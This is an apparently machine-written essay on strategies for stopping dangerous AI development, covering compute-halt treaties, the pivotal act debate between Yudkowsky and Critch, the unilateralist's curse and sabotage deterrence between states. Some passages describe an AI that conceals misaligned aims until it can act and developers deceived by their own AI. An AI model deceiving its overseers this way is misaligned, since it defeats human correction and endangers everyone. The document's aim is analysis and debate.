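Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance has drawn criticism even from people who share his worry about dangerous inventions. Maxwell Tabarrok, who defends Enlightenment values against it, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He notes that states have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, often of their own people. A state that had to stay in power to keep the world safe would have a reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most powerful weapons and AI for itself. Having the power to prevent disasters would not give its rulers a motive to do so. As an example, he notes that governments could end wasteful farm subsidies today, but most keep them because a small group benefits.

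Readers of the essay replied that Bostrom analyses surveillance more than he recommends it, and that the strength of his case depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but pointed to a passage in which Bostrom writes that civilisation would need such surveillance to deal with certain inventions. Another reader objected that surveillance could be temporary and limited to particular activities, but noted that discovering an antidote isn't enough, because a vaccine has to reach almost everyone to stop a virus that was released only once. Bostrom had conceded that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

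Tabarrok's objections apply only partly to a compute regime, which would leave rival states and their armies in place. He accepts that moderate international policing of particular technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could do some good. Counting chips in data centres seems close to what he would allow. But if the limit shrank so far that inspectors entered people's homes, the regime would become much more like the one he attacks.

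In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes. He asks whether anyone could design surveillance that protects liberty as well as lives. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, and he is surprised that it has done so little harm with its information. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means surveillance with very strong guarantees, since no one can prove mathematically how an institution will behave. He sees a lot of room for improvement, because most surveillance services have had little outside oversight or competition and rarely share the work among people with different motives. So far this is a research programme, not a design. The comparison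 with Apple is also weak because, as he says, Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over him.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's response to Bostrom's paper in the same journal, *Global Policy*, warns that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If creeping totalitarianism radicalised more people, governments might respond with more surveillance, which would radicalise still more.

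A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens, but we can calculate when it would matter. If surveillance stops 90 per cent of the people who would destroy a city given the chance, their number would have to grow tenfold before the world was no safer than without surveillance. If it stops only half, their number would only have to double, so mediocre surveillance is the most likely to make things worse.

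Ćirković would start by mapping which technologies are dangerous and how they depend on one another, so that governments could steer research away from them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism, and defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism, since Bostrom's measures are meant to be proportionate to the threat. A good map would help a compute regime keep its research ban narrow. But no one can yet reliably predict which AI methods will lead to a dangerous system.

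### A halt that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a halt governments introduce as a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares the governments to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. The danger of launching a superintelligence is immediate and the benefits come later, so postponing the launch may seem sensible each time the date arrives. Even perfectly consistent decision-makers could keep postponing it. If they are usually neither very old nor very ill, waiting a few decades suits them, and by then others like them will have replaced them. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion over timing has no competitors.

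Requiring consensus makes an unnecessary halt even harder to end. Suppose the danger has passed and each of two governments is willing to end the halt in 30 per cent of years, independently of the other. Both will be willing in only 9 per cent of years, so the halt will last about eleven more years on average, compared with about three if the decision belonged to one government alone.

Some of the conditions for lifting a halt may also be hard to meet while it lasts. Scher and colleagues want a long record of successful alignment research first. But if Bostrom is right that such research goes fastest on the real system, a ban on building it would slow the research needed to end the ban. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and misuse before lifting the halt. These concerns are reasonable, but some may never be fully solved.

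An obvious sign that a halt was becoming permanent would be that officials kept postponing its review, or added new conditions for lifting it each time someone met one. Cuts to alignment research would be another sign, since a government that expected to lift the halt would want the research finished. Bostrom thinks a halt is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI, because such a movement may stigmatise the idea of superintelligence.

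### Secret and military programmes

A government that believes its rivals are cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Barnett thinks some states may keep inspectors out of military data centres. Even a state with no secret programme would then have to convince its rivals that it has none. Satellite images and other evidence gathered from a distance can help, but they may also produce false alarms. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict.

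Governments could also write the loophole into the law by exempting national security from a halt. AI development would then move from companies to the armed forces, where outsiders could not see it. Bostrom expects that this would bring more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup, and perhaps less competent alignment work.

The shortage of experts gives some protection against secret AI programmes. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into one without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were building a bomb. A worldwide ban on AI research would remove that clue, because everyone would stop publishing at once. Inspectors would instead have to look for leading researchers who took unexplained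 government jobs, large chip purchases just before the treaty took effect, or a military base that suddenly needed much more electricity.

Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to either risk a hidden project succeeding or take the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Leaders might make that choice based on a few satellite photographs.

### Collapse, and the jump that follows

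If the treaty collapsed, its members could face a sudden jump in AI capability. Chips and training methods can go on improving during a halt while the largest training runs stay banned. This creates an overhang, a stock of better chips and methods that developers can use for large training runs once the halt ends. Bostrom thinks such a jump would be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

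Under the draft treaty, monitored factories would go on making chips. If a country had a million H100-equivalents when the treaty collapsed, they could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than 8,000 times the treaty's limit. If training methods had also improved threefold a year for ten years, each operation would achieve as much as 59,000 did at the start. A research ban that slowed this progress to a tenth of its usual rate would reduce that gain from 59,000-fold to threefold. The research ban would therefore prevent most of this overhang, and a halt that limited only chips would be much more dangerous to end.

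The treaty would also give other countries little time to react. If a government expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the site could perform fifty times the banned amount of computation in the six days the treaty allows for an explanation and an inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if members destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and members' willingness to enforce the rules.

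Overhang is a weaker argument against having a halt at all, because the same chips and methods would arrive without one, and sooner. A halt takes away the chance to gain experience with each generation of AI before the next arrives, but it gives more time for alignment research. If that research went well, even a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ended might be safer than gradual progress would have been, but if governments neglected it, they would face the jump little better prepared than before.

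Inspectors could track the danger of members leaving the treaty by estimating every year how large a model each could train within a month of leaving. A rapid rise in that estimate would be a warning sign, as would a member building far more chips than its permitted uses required. Economic trouble would be another. Bostrom thinks a pause could cause a recession and make countries more willing to fight over what they had.

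### Three kinds of pause

Which of these failures is most likely depends on who does the pausing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three cases:

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions | A competitor catches up | The lead may be too short to be useful |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government changes its mind | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, a seizure of power by the government, a pause that lasts too long |
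| States agree on an international ban | The members agree to end it, or it collapses | A permanent ban or global tyranny if enforcement is tight; secret programmes if it is loose |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no inspectors and ends by itself. But he thinks the current lead is at most a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead. A government could let developers proceed once they met a safety standard, which might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough. An international ban with no military exemption could avoid some of the dangers of a national one, but it would be more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere.

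He also suggests a much smaller measure than a worldwide ban. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and both close to a dangerous system, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. No one would have to search homes or question researchers, and a few months would add little to the overhang. But the two governments would have to recognise the right moment, and pausing too early might leave people unwilling to try again.

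## One developer acting alone to stop all others

Monitoring the world's chips requires the United States and China to reach an agreement and keep it for decades. Some people who doubt this will happen have looked for plans that need no one's consent. The best known is Yudkowsky's pivotal act, in which the first developer with a powerful and obedient AI uses it to stop all other developers.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues use the term "pivotal act" strictly. According to the *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, researchers had settled by late 2021 on using it for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Such an event either secures a good outcome for humanity or makes one much more likely. The narrow definition stops people from calling any mildly useful work pivotal. An AI that proved mathematical theorems might help alignment researchers, but it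 wouldn't qualify, because rival developers would carry on as before.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls his GPU example "burn all GPUs" and imagines an AI that builds microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips. He writes that he doesn't advocate this and that it would be needlessly hard to do safely, because the machines would have to operate throughout a very complicated world. The example shows roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to keep anyone else from destroying the world. He thinks every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme for mainstream politics, so he uses one he doesn't endorse and doesn't have to defend. Burning the chips once wouldn't be enough, since factories could make more.

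### The argument for acting alone

The argument in *AGI Ruin* and in earlier writing by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has roughly these steps:

1. A misaligned AGI could kill everyone, so one unsafe project anywhere is enough for disaster.
2. Soon after one developer can build AGI, several others will be able to.
3. Governments and companies won't coordinate well enough to stop them all.
4. Without coordination, only a very powerful AI could stop them.
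5. An AI built for one limited task may be easier to align than an AI with general authority over the future, so the first developer may have one that it can safely use.
6. That developer should therefore use it to stop the rest.

Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that if all the large developers held back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both chips and training methods stopped worldwide. He also writes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop determined rivals, and that if people could stop them without such an AI, they could do it today.

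Step 5 has a longer history. MIRI (2017) described a route to a good future in which someone first ends the "acute risk period", and humanity then uses a long stable period to work out what it wants. The AI used to end the risk would have only the abilities needed for that task, because each extra ability would make alignment harder. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was a forecast of how things might go well, and that MIRI wasn't planning to build AGI itself.

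*Task AGI*, another Arbital entry, gives several reasons why a limited AI might be easier to align. The AI could ask its users questions before and during the work. Its designers could limit its power to what the task required, and the task would have an end. They would need to describe only one job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, instead of everything people value. The entry suggests these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

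Giving an AI only a narrow task may not make it safe, because the task can still require dangerous abilities. An AI that could destroy every GPU could probably also destroy every person. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only because its designers have actively prevented a meltdown.

The argument depends most on step 3. If governments can coordinate, no one needs to take the risks of acting alone, and the less likely coordination seems, the greater the risks people will accept. Suppose a developer's AI has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned and would otherwise kill everyone, and that a successful act has a 20 per cent chance of ending in permanent dictatorship. Acting then gives a 48 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.8) of avoiding both disasters. If the only alternative is an international agreement, acting is better when the agreement has less than a 48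 per cent chance of succeeding in time. Someone who put that chance at 2 per cent would act even if the AI were 95 per cent likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could carry out such an act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that one unsafe project would be enough, but he rejects the conclusion that one developer should therefore force all others to stop. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, considers ways a developer might forcibly shut down other projects, including nonviolent ways. The developer might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with AI-written campaigns against them, or show what it could do and demand that they shut down.

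He expects a plan like this to do harm long before anyone carries it out. A developer would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. They would find it hard to work honestly with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well, and a new employee who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. If the team gained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves.

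Employees change jobs, so other developers would hear of the plan and might fear for their property and even their lives. Each would then have more reason to win the race, both to protect itself and to make sure its own ideas about safety prevailed, and would take more risks to do so. A plan meant to end the race could therefore make it faster and more dangerous before anyone carried the plan out.

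Critch also thinks the argument contains a fallacy. Even if someone must stop the unsafe projects, it doesn't follow that the first developer of AGI must do it, or must use the AGI to do it. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

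He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, preferably without explosives. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and use these weapons themselves. An AI that attacked other people's property would be frightening even if it worked as intended, and its developers might not know if it was deceiving them.

Events since 2022 only partly support the argument that outsiders will respond to AI in a way that makes a pivotal act unnecessary. AI companies have demonstrated many surprising abilities, and governments have begun to track chips. But no government has yet limited how much training anyone may do, which is the response that would remove the need for a pivotal act.

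### A process spread over many actors

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agreed that humanity may need a large change of direction, but thought many institutions could bring it about in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

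This system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. He thinks a process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because no one would keep alarming others by preparing to act alone. He admits that a process would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

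Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected the answer would be a world dictatorship. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

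Other readers noted that a sensitive detector would disable innocent people's computers, while a less sensitive one would miss a well-hidden AI. If the network watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would make a thousand mistaken attacks a year, some of them perhaps on computers in hospitals or in countries that had never agreed to the system. Its operators could keep updating the detectors, but an AI could attack the updates too. One reader proposed having a person check every alarm, which would reduce mistakes but also slow the response.

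Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a process isn't safer just because more people take part. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Extra steps could likewise slow the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it. He wanted people to discuss both kinds of plan, so that humanity would be better prepared if it needed a pivotal act. Another copy of the discussion includes a gentler act he liked, in which AGI is used to build detailed simulations of human brains and run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could work on alignment, though someone would still have to keep rival projects from finishing first.

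Another commenter thought that a developer's initial attitude would hardly matter, because a developer with an aligned AI could ask it whether to act alone, and the AI would correct a bad plan. This doesn't address Critch's concern about the years before the AI exists. Asking the AI would also be dangerous if it were misaligned, because the developer might follow harmful advice.

The most serious reply is that no one had named an acceptable process. One participant suspected that neither Critch nor Yudkowsky could describe a route to safety without politically unthinkable elements, and another knew of no alternative as concrete as a surprise act by one developer. That complaint was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues spreads the work over many states and specifies thresholds, inspections and deadlines, though governments may still refuse to sign it.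 The draft comes from MIRI, the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had already made policy and communications a higher priority than research, and MIRI (2025) holds that stopping the race will require international coordination.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning developer has a reason to distrust its own decision to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, the member most likely to take it is the one who has overestimated its value the most.

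Suppose each actor has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and N actors judge independently. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. In practice their errors won't be independent, because developers read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 per cent however many there were.

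The physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how a conscientious person can end up in this position. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer who feared a reckless rival could likewise overestimate that rival's progress.

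The curse also supports part of the case for a pivotal act. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a deadly AI safe to launch, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will launch one. That is a good reason to want someone to stop them all, but there is also reason to doubt whichever developer volunteers, since it may simply be the one with the most inflated opinion of its own AI.

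Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such a group should become less willing to act alone, and they describe three ways of doing so:

- **Talking it over.** The members share their evidence and reasoning, and may end up agreeing. This fails if they don't know who the others are, if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information is itself dangerous. A developer that revealed a planned pivotal act would also give its targets time to prepare.
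- **Discounting one's own judgement.** Each member assumes that its own estimate is the most favourable in the group, and acts only if the step still looks good. In one of their examples, where a typical error is 1, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54, and four should require at least 1. This needs a rough idea of how many others could act, and more careful reasoning than most people manage.
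- **Deferring to the group.** The members follow existing laws, hold a vote, or do what they think a majority would choose. This is difficult between countries, where there may be no relevant law, and a vote is of little use if one member will ignore the result.

Voting can help a great deal. Suppose each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a harmful step. Requiring three votes would cut the chance of the step going ahead to less than 1 per cent, from 41 per cent if any one of them could act alone. But requiring all five to agree would create the opposite problem. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing a good step, there would be a 41 per cent chance that someone blocked it. Voting also raises the question of who should vote, since only a few AI companies would be able to carry out a pivotal act, while everyone else would have to live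 with the result.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this the main objection. If a society is already too reluctant to let individuals act, more deference will make things worse. But even if people who act alone have done more good than harm on average, that is little reassurance about a pivotal act. People could argue about Ellsberg's leak afterwards and learn from it, which they couldn't do after a pivotal act that killed everyone.

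Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often correct for the curse without anyone having to calculate. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will probably reveal its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

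### How the act could fail

The worst failure is that the AI proves misaligned when it begins the act. Developers can test an AI on smaller tasks, but they can't rehearse destroying the world's chips, and an AI that was concealing its aims might behave well until it had the power to destroy them. The prospects for a trustworthy AI were poor in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an insider who thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but writes that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The article also quotes a view from inside OpenAI that no laboratory has solved alignment. If these views are right, step 5 of the argument fails for now, and no developer has an AI fit for a pivotal act, even if everyone else is about to build a dangerous one.

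The act might also succeed only partly. Suppose it destroyed 90 per cent of rivals' chips and no one made any more. If the compute needed for a given model fell threefold a year, the rivals could train the same models as before on their remaining chips after about two years. At 60-fold, the fastest rate that Barnett cites, it would take them about seven months. They would also have a grievance and a strong reason to hide. Some of the chips would belong to states with nuclear weapons, which might interpret the sudden failure of their computers as the start of a war. These states would probably blame the developer's government whether or not it had known of the plan.

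Even if one developer stopped all the others, it might gain little time, because of what *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (Cederborg, 2024) calls "internal time pressure". The people in charge of the AI might still be in a hurry, for example because they want cures for dying relatives or fear that a colleague would seize control. If they then rushed to build a more powerful AI, they would not get the long stable period that stopping the others was supposed to provide.

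A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* complains that the term "pivotal act" leads people to look for "heroic actions", when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Aviation became safe through thousands of small improvements, many of them made after crashes. That is a good reason to prefer gradual measures when mistakes are survivable, but Yudkowsky's argument is about a danger that may allow no second attempt.

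### Giving the power back

A developer that had stopped all its rivals could probably overrule governments as well. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI when Critch wrote, agrees that a few people must not decide humanity's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but thinks that without one, whoever can prevent extinction should do so. He thinks they should remove the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He compares locking in today's values to letting the ancient Romans lock in theirs.

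Soares is fairly optimistic about this second step because, once no one could destroy the world with AGI, people would have time to design a good process. He also thinks that anyone wise enough to align an AGI would probably be wise enough not to want to rule, and he finds the alignment researchers he knows unusually wary of ruling. But company executives, investors or a government could take control of the AI instead of the researchers, and the people in charge might have risen to their positions by being good at keeping power.

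A limited AI, which follows orders, would make the temptation to misuse it last longer. According to *Task AGI*, people who build an AI that acts on its own are tempted mainly while they are building it, when they can still choose its goals. Users of a limited AI are tempted every time they give it an order. After having it burn the GPUs, they could ask it to win an election or silence a critic.

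A developer that carried out a pivotal act would have to keep watching for new AI projects, because the danger would return if it stopped watching. Supporters sometimes compare the act to putting out a fire before asking everyone's opinion, but a fire brigade goes home afterwards and the city can dismiss its chief. The developer could safely hand over power only to something else that could do the watching, such as a system for controlling computing power or an AI that stayed in charge. If neither was ready, even a sincere developer could justify keeping power for longer.

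No one could easily check that the handover was complete. As Barnett notes, a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. A company might publicly surrender its AI to a new world assembly while an employee kept the copy that had made the company powerful. Agreeing on the recipient and the procedure beforehand would help, but a surprise attack depends on secrecy, so the developer could hardly negotiate with the governments whose data centres it was about to disable.

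### What leading developers say

In 2022 Critch wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to favour pivotal acts. In 2026 the leading developers publicly asked for coordination, as did the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In June Anthropic called for a way for developers to pause together. Under its conditions, as reported by Quartz (2026), several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately say whether they would join, according to Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026).

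Anthropic declined to pause alone, saying in a passage quoted by Lawfare that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wants. It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A pause by one company is very different from an attack on its rivals, and much easier to reverse. But Anthropic's argument against pausing alone and the argument for a pivotal act both rest on the premise that it matters who is in front when AI becomes dangerous. A company that stays in front for this reason may one day be able to stop all the others, even if it never planned to.

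Public statements can't settle what a company would do if it were able to stop all others. A developer that planned a pivotal act would have to keep it secret, and one that sincerely ruled it out could change its mind. Fortune (2026) notes that in February Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge, which was not to train any model until it could be sure its precautions were good enough. A promise to give up control of the world would be harder to keep, and perhaps no one could enforce it by the time anyone wanted to.

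## States acting alone: sabotage, preventive strikes and racing for dominance

A company about to overrule every government would alarm foreign governments, and they could act themselves instead of relying on its promises. A government can spy on, hack or bomb a foreign AI project. It can also try to build superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. Neither plan needs a rival's consent, so both appeal to people who think a treaty is hopeless.

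American analysts now openly discuss intervening to stop China from reaching AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials use a simulated scenario to rehearse when and how they would do so. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the CNAS report's author wants the government to start preparing. The options he wants it to examine include bombing Chinese data centres, though he says planners must consider the risk of a general war. Yet CNAS also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons. If that is right, a country could lose the race and recover, and there would be much less reason to risk a war to stop a rival from getting there first.

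### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known theory of sabotage between states, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Under this theory, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They have a reason to do so whether or not they expect the project to succeed, because a state that kept control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone, including itself. If every government expects to be sabotaged, none should try to gain sole control.

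The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying, move on to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if these failed. The next step up is a wider war. States would agree on the ladder in advance so that each step works as a warning and the other side can back down before the next.

MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are building, the facilities are vulnerable, and both sides roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first two conditions largely hold. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most laboratories is lax. For the third, they propose a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AIs. They want governments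 to discuss such lines, allow inspections and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

### Would it deter anyone?

AI improves gradually, so no single step is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single advance seems worth a war. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty on AI chips, adds that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They also think a vague red line can still deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be.

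A blackout, however, is obvious to everyone, while a laboratory could go from mostly to fully automated research without any change visible by satellite. The distinction was already becoming less clear by October 2026, judging by METR's estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

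Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is about to reach superintelligence. Spies detect this 80 per cent of the time, but wrongly report it in 10 per cent of the other years. About seven alarms in ten would then be false, and a government that bombed on every alarm would usually be starting a war over a threat that didn't exist. This danger would remain even if superintelligence were impossible. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that one side only has to believe that the other will soon be able to take over.

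Another objection is that the threatened punishment is too small. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses roughly the same thing, its project, whether it gives in to the threat or is sabotaged. A government that expects sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten therefore has a one in ten chance of superintelligence if it races and no chance if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, who must spend money on protection and may switch to less alarming methods. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but to make a rival give up, a state would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and the next step up from sabotage is war.

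A rival may not believe such a threat. In 2018 the US government said it might answer some very damaging non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, because peace then depended on both sides knowing they could not get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

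Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about pre-emption, not retaliation. They argue that its critics are really objecting to the race itself, since states would be tempted to attack a rival's project even if no one had thought of MAIM, and that agreed steps are better than improvised ones. This answers critics who blame MAIM for the temptation, but Mazarr wants to reduce the temptation by making attacks futile. Under this proposal, the United States would promise not to attack Chinese AI projects, while keeping up with them and hiding, dispersing and defending its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry harder to disable.

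Hendrycks therefore wants data centres left exposed to attack, so that no one can race safely, while Mazarr wants them protected, so that no one gains by attacking. Partial protection could be worse than either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a state that wanted to stop one would have only missiles left.

Which camp is right depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps at different times in different fields, so that no single step lets one country dominate. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending MAIM, replies that a short lead matters more when progress speeds up. A six-month lead is normally worth six months of progress, but if AI made research ten times as fast, the same lead would be worth five years of progress at the normal pace. At the doubled pace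 that METR estimates for Anthropic, it is worth one year, which is uncomfortable for a rival but probably not a reason for war. That could change quickly if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

Stealing the leader's model is a less violent way to close the gap. The same commenter counts theft as sabotage because it takes away the leader's advantage. It destroys nothing and is less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But if the stolen model is misaligned, two governments will have it, and neither can be sure of getting rid of it.

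### Winning first

A state or alliance could try to outpace its rivals instead of stopping them, aiming for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to override all others. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed a version of this called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer its benefits to countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by holding out.

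Amodei has kept the goal but changed his mind about speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, though not in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In November 2026 he still insisted that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, which is the premise of the entente. But since September 2026 he has called for a slowdown, while the 2024 plan depended on scaling up quickly. Democracies could slow down and still be first if their lead is long enough to use some of it on safety, or if China slows down too. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind.

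Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single American project to reach superintelligence first, because it would be too big to hide and China would have strong reason to sabotage it. That reason would grow stronger as the project seemed closer to succeeding. Amodei himself has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Hendrycks and Khoja quote this as evidence that rivals should take the danger seriously. An entente that promised to use its power well would still be asking China to trust it with the power to destroy the Chinese state. China is no more likely to accept that than the United States would be in its place.

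Winning the race also achieves nothing if the superintelligence is misaligned, and racing leaves less time to find out. Even if it is aligned, the coalition may not last. Democracies in an alliance can restrain one another while each needs the others' soldiers, factories and money. A member that controlled a superintelligence might need none of these, which would leave one government in control and its former allies unable to restrain it. That government would be democratic at first, but voters could remove its leaders only if the people in charge of the AI kept obeying election results.

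*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties within each. This safeguard would have to be set up in advance, and it would let each country withhold something the others needed. However, the coalition would be slower and more prone to disputes, and it might lose the race.

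The urge to win the AI race depends on the belief that the first country to finish will stay ahead. A RAND analysis from July 2026 suggests that this isn't certain, because in intermediate scenarios a country that loses the initial race but copes better with AI accidents and disruption could still pull ahead later. This argument holds only if the winner lets the losers keep competing, and a decisive strategic advantage would allow it to stop them.

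### Models and war games

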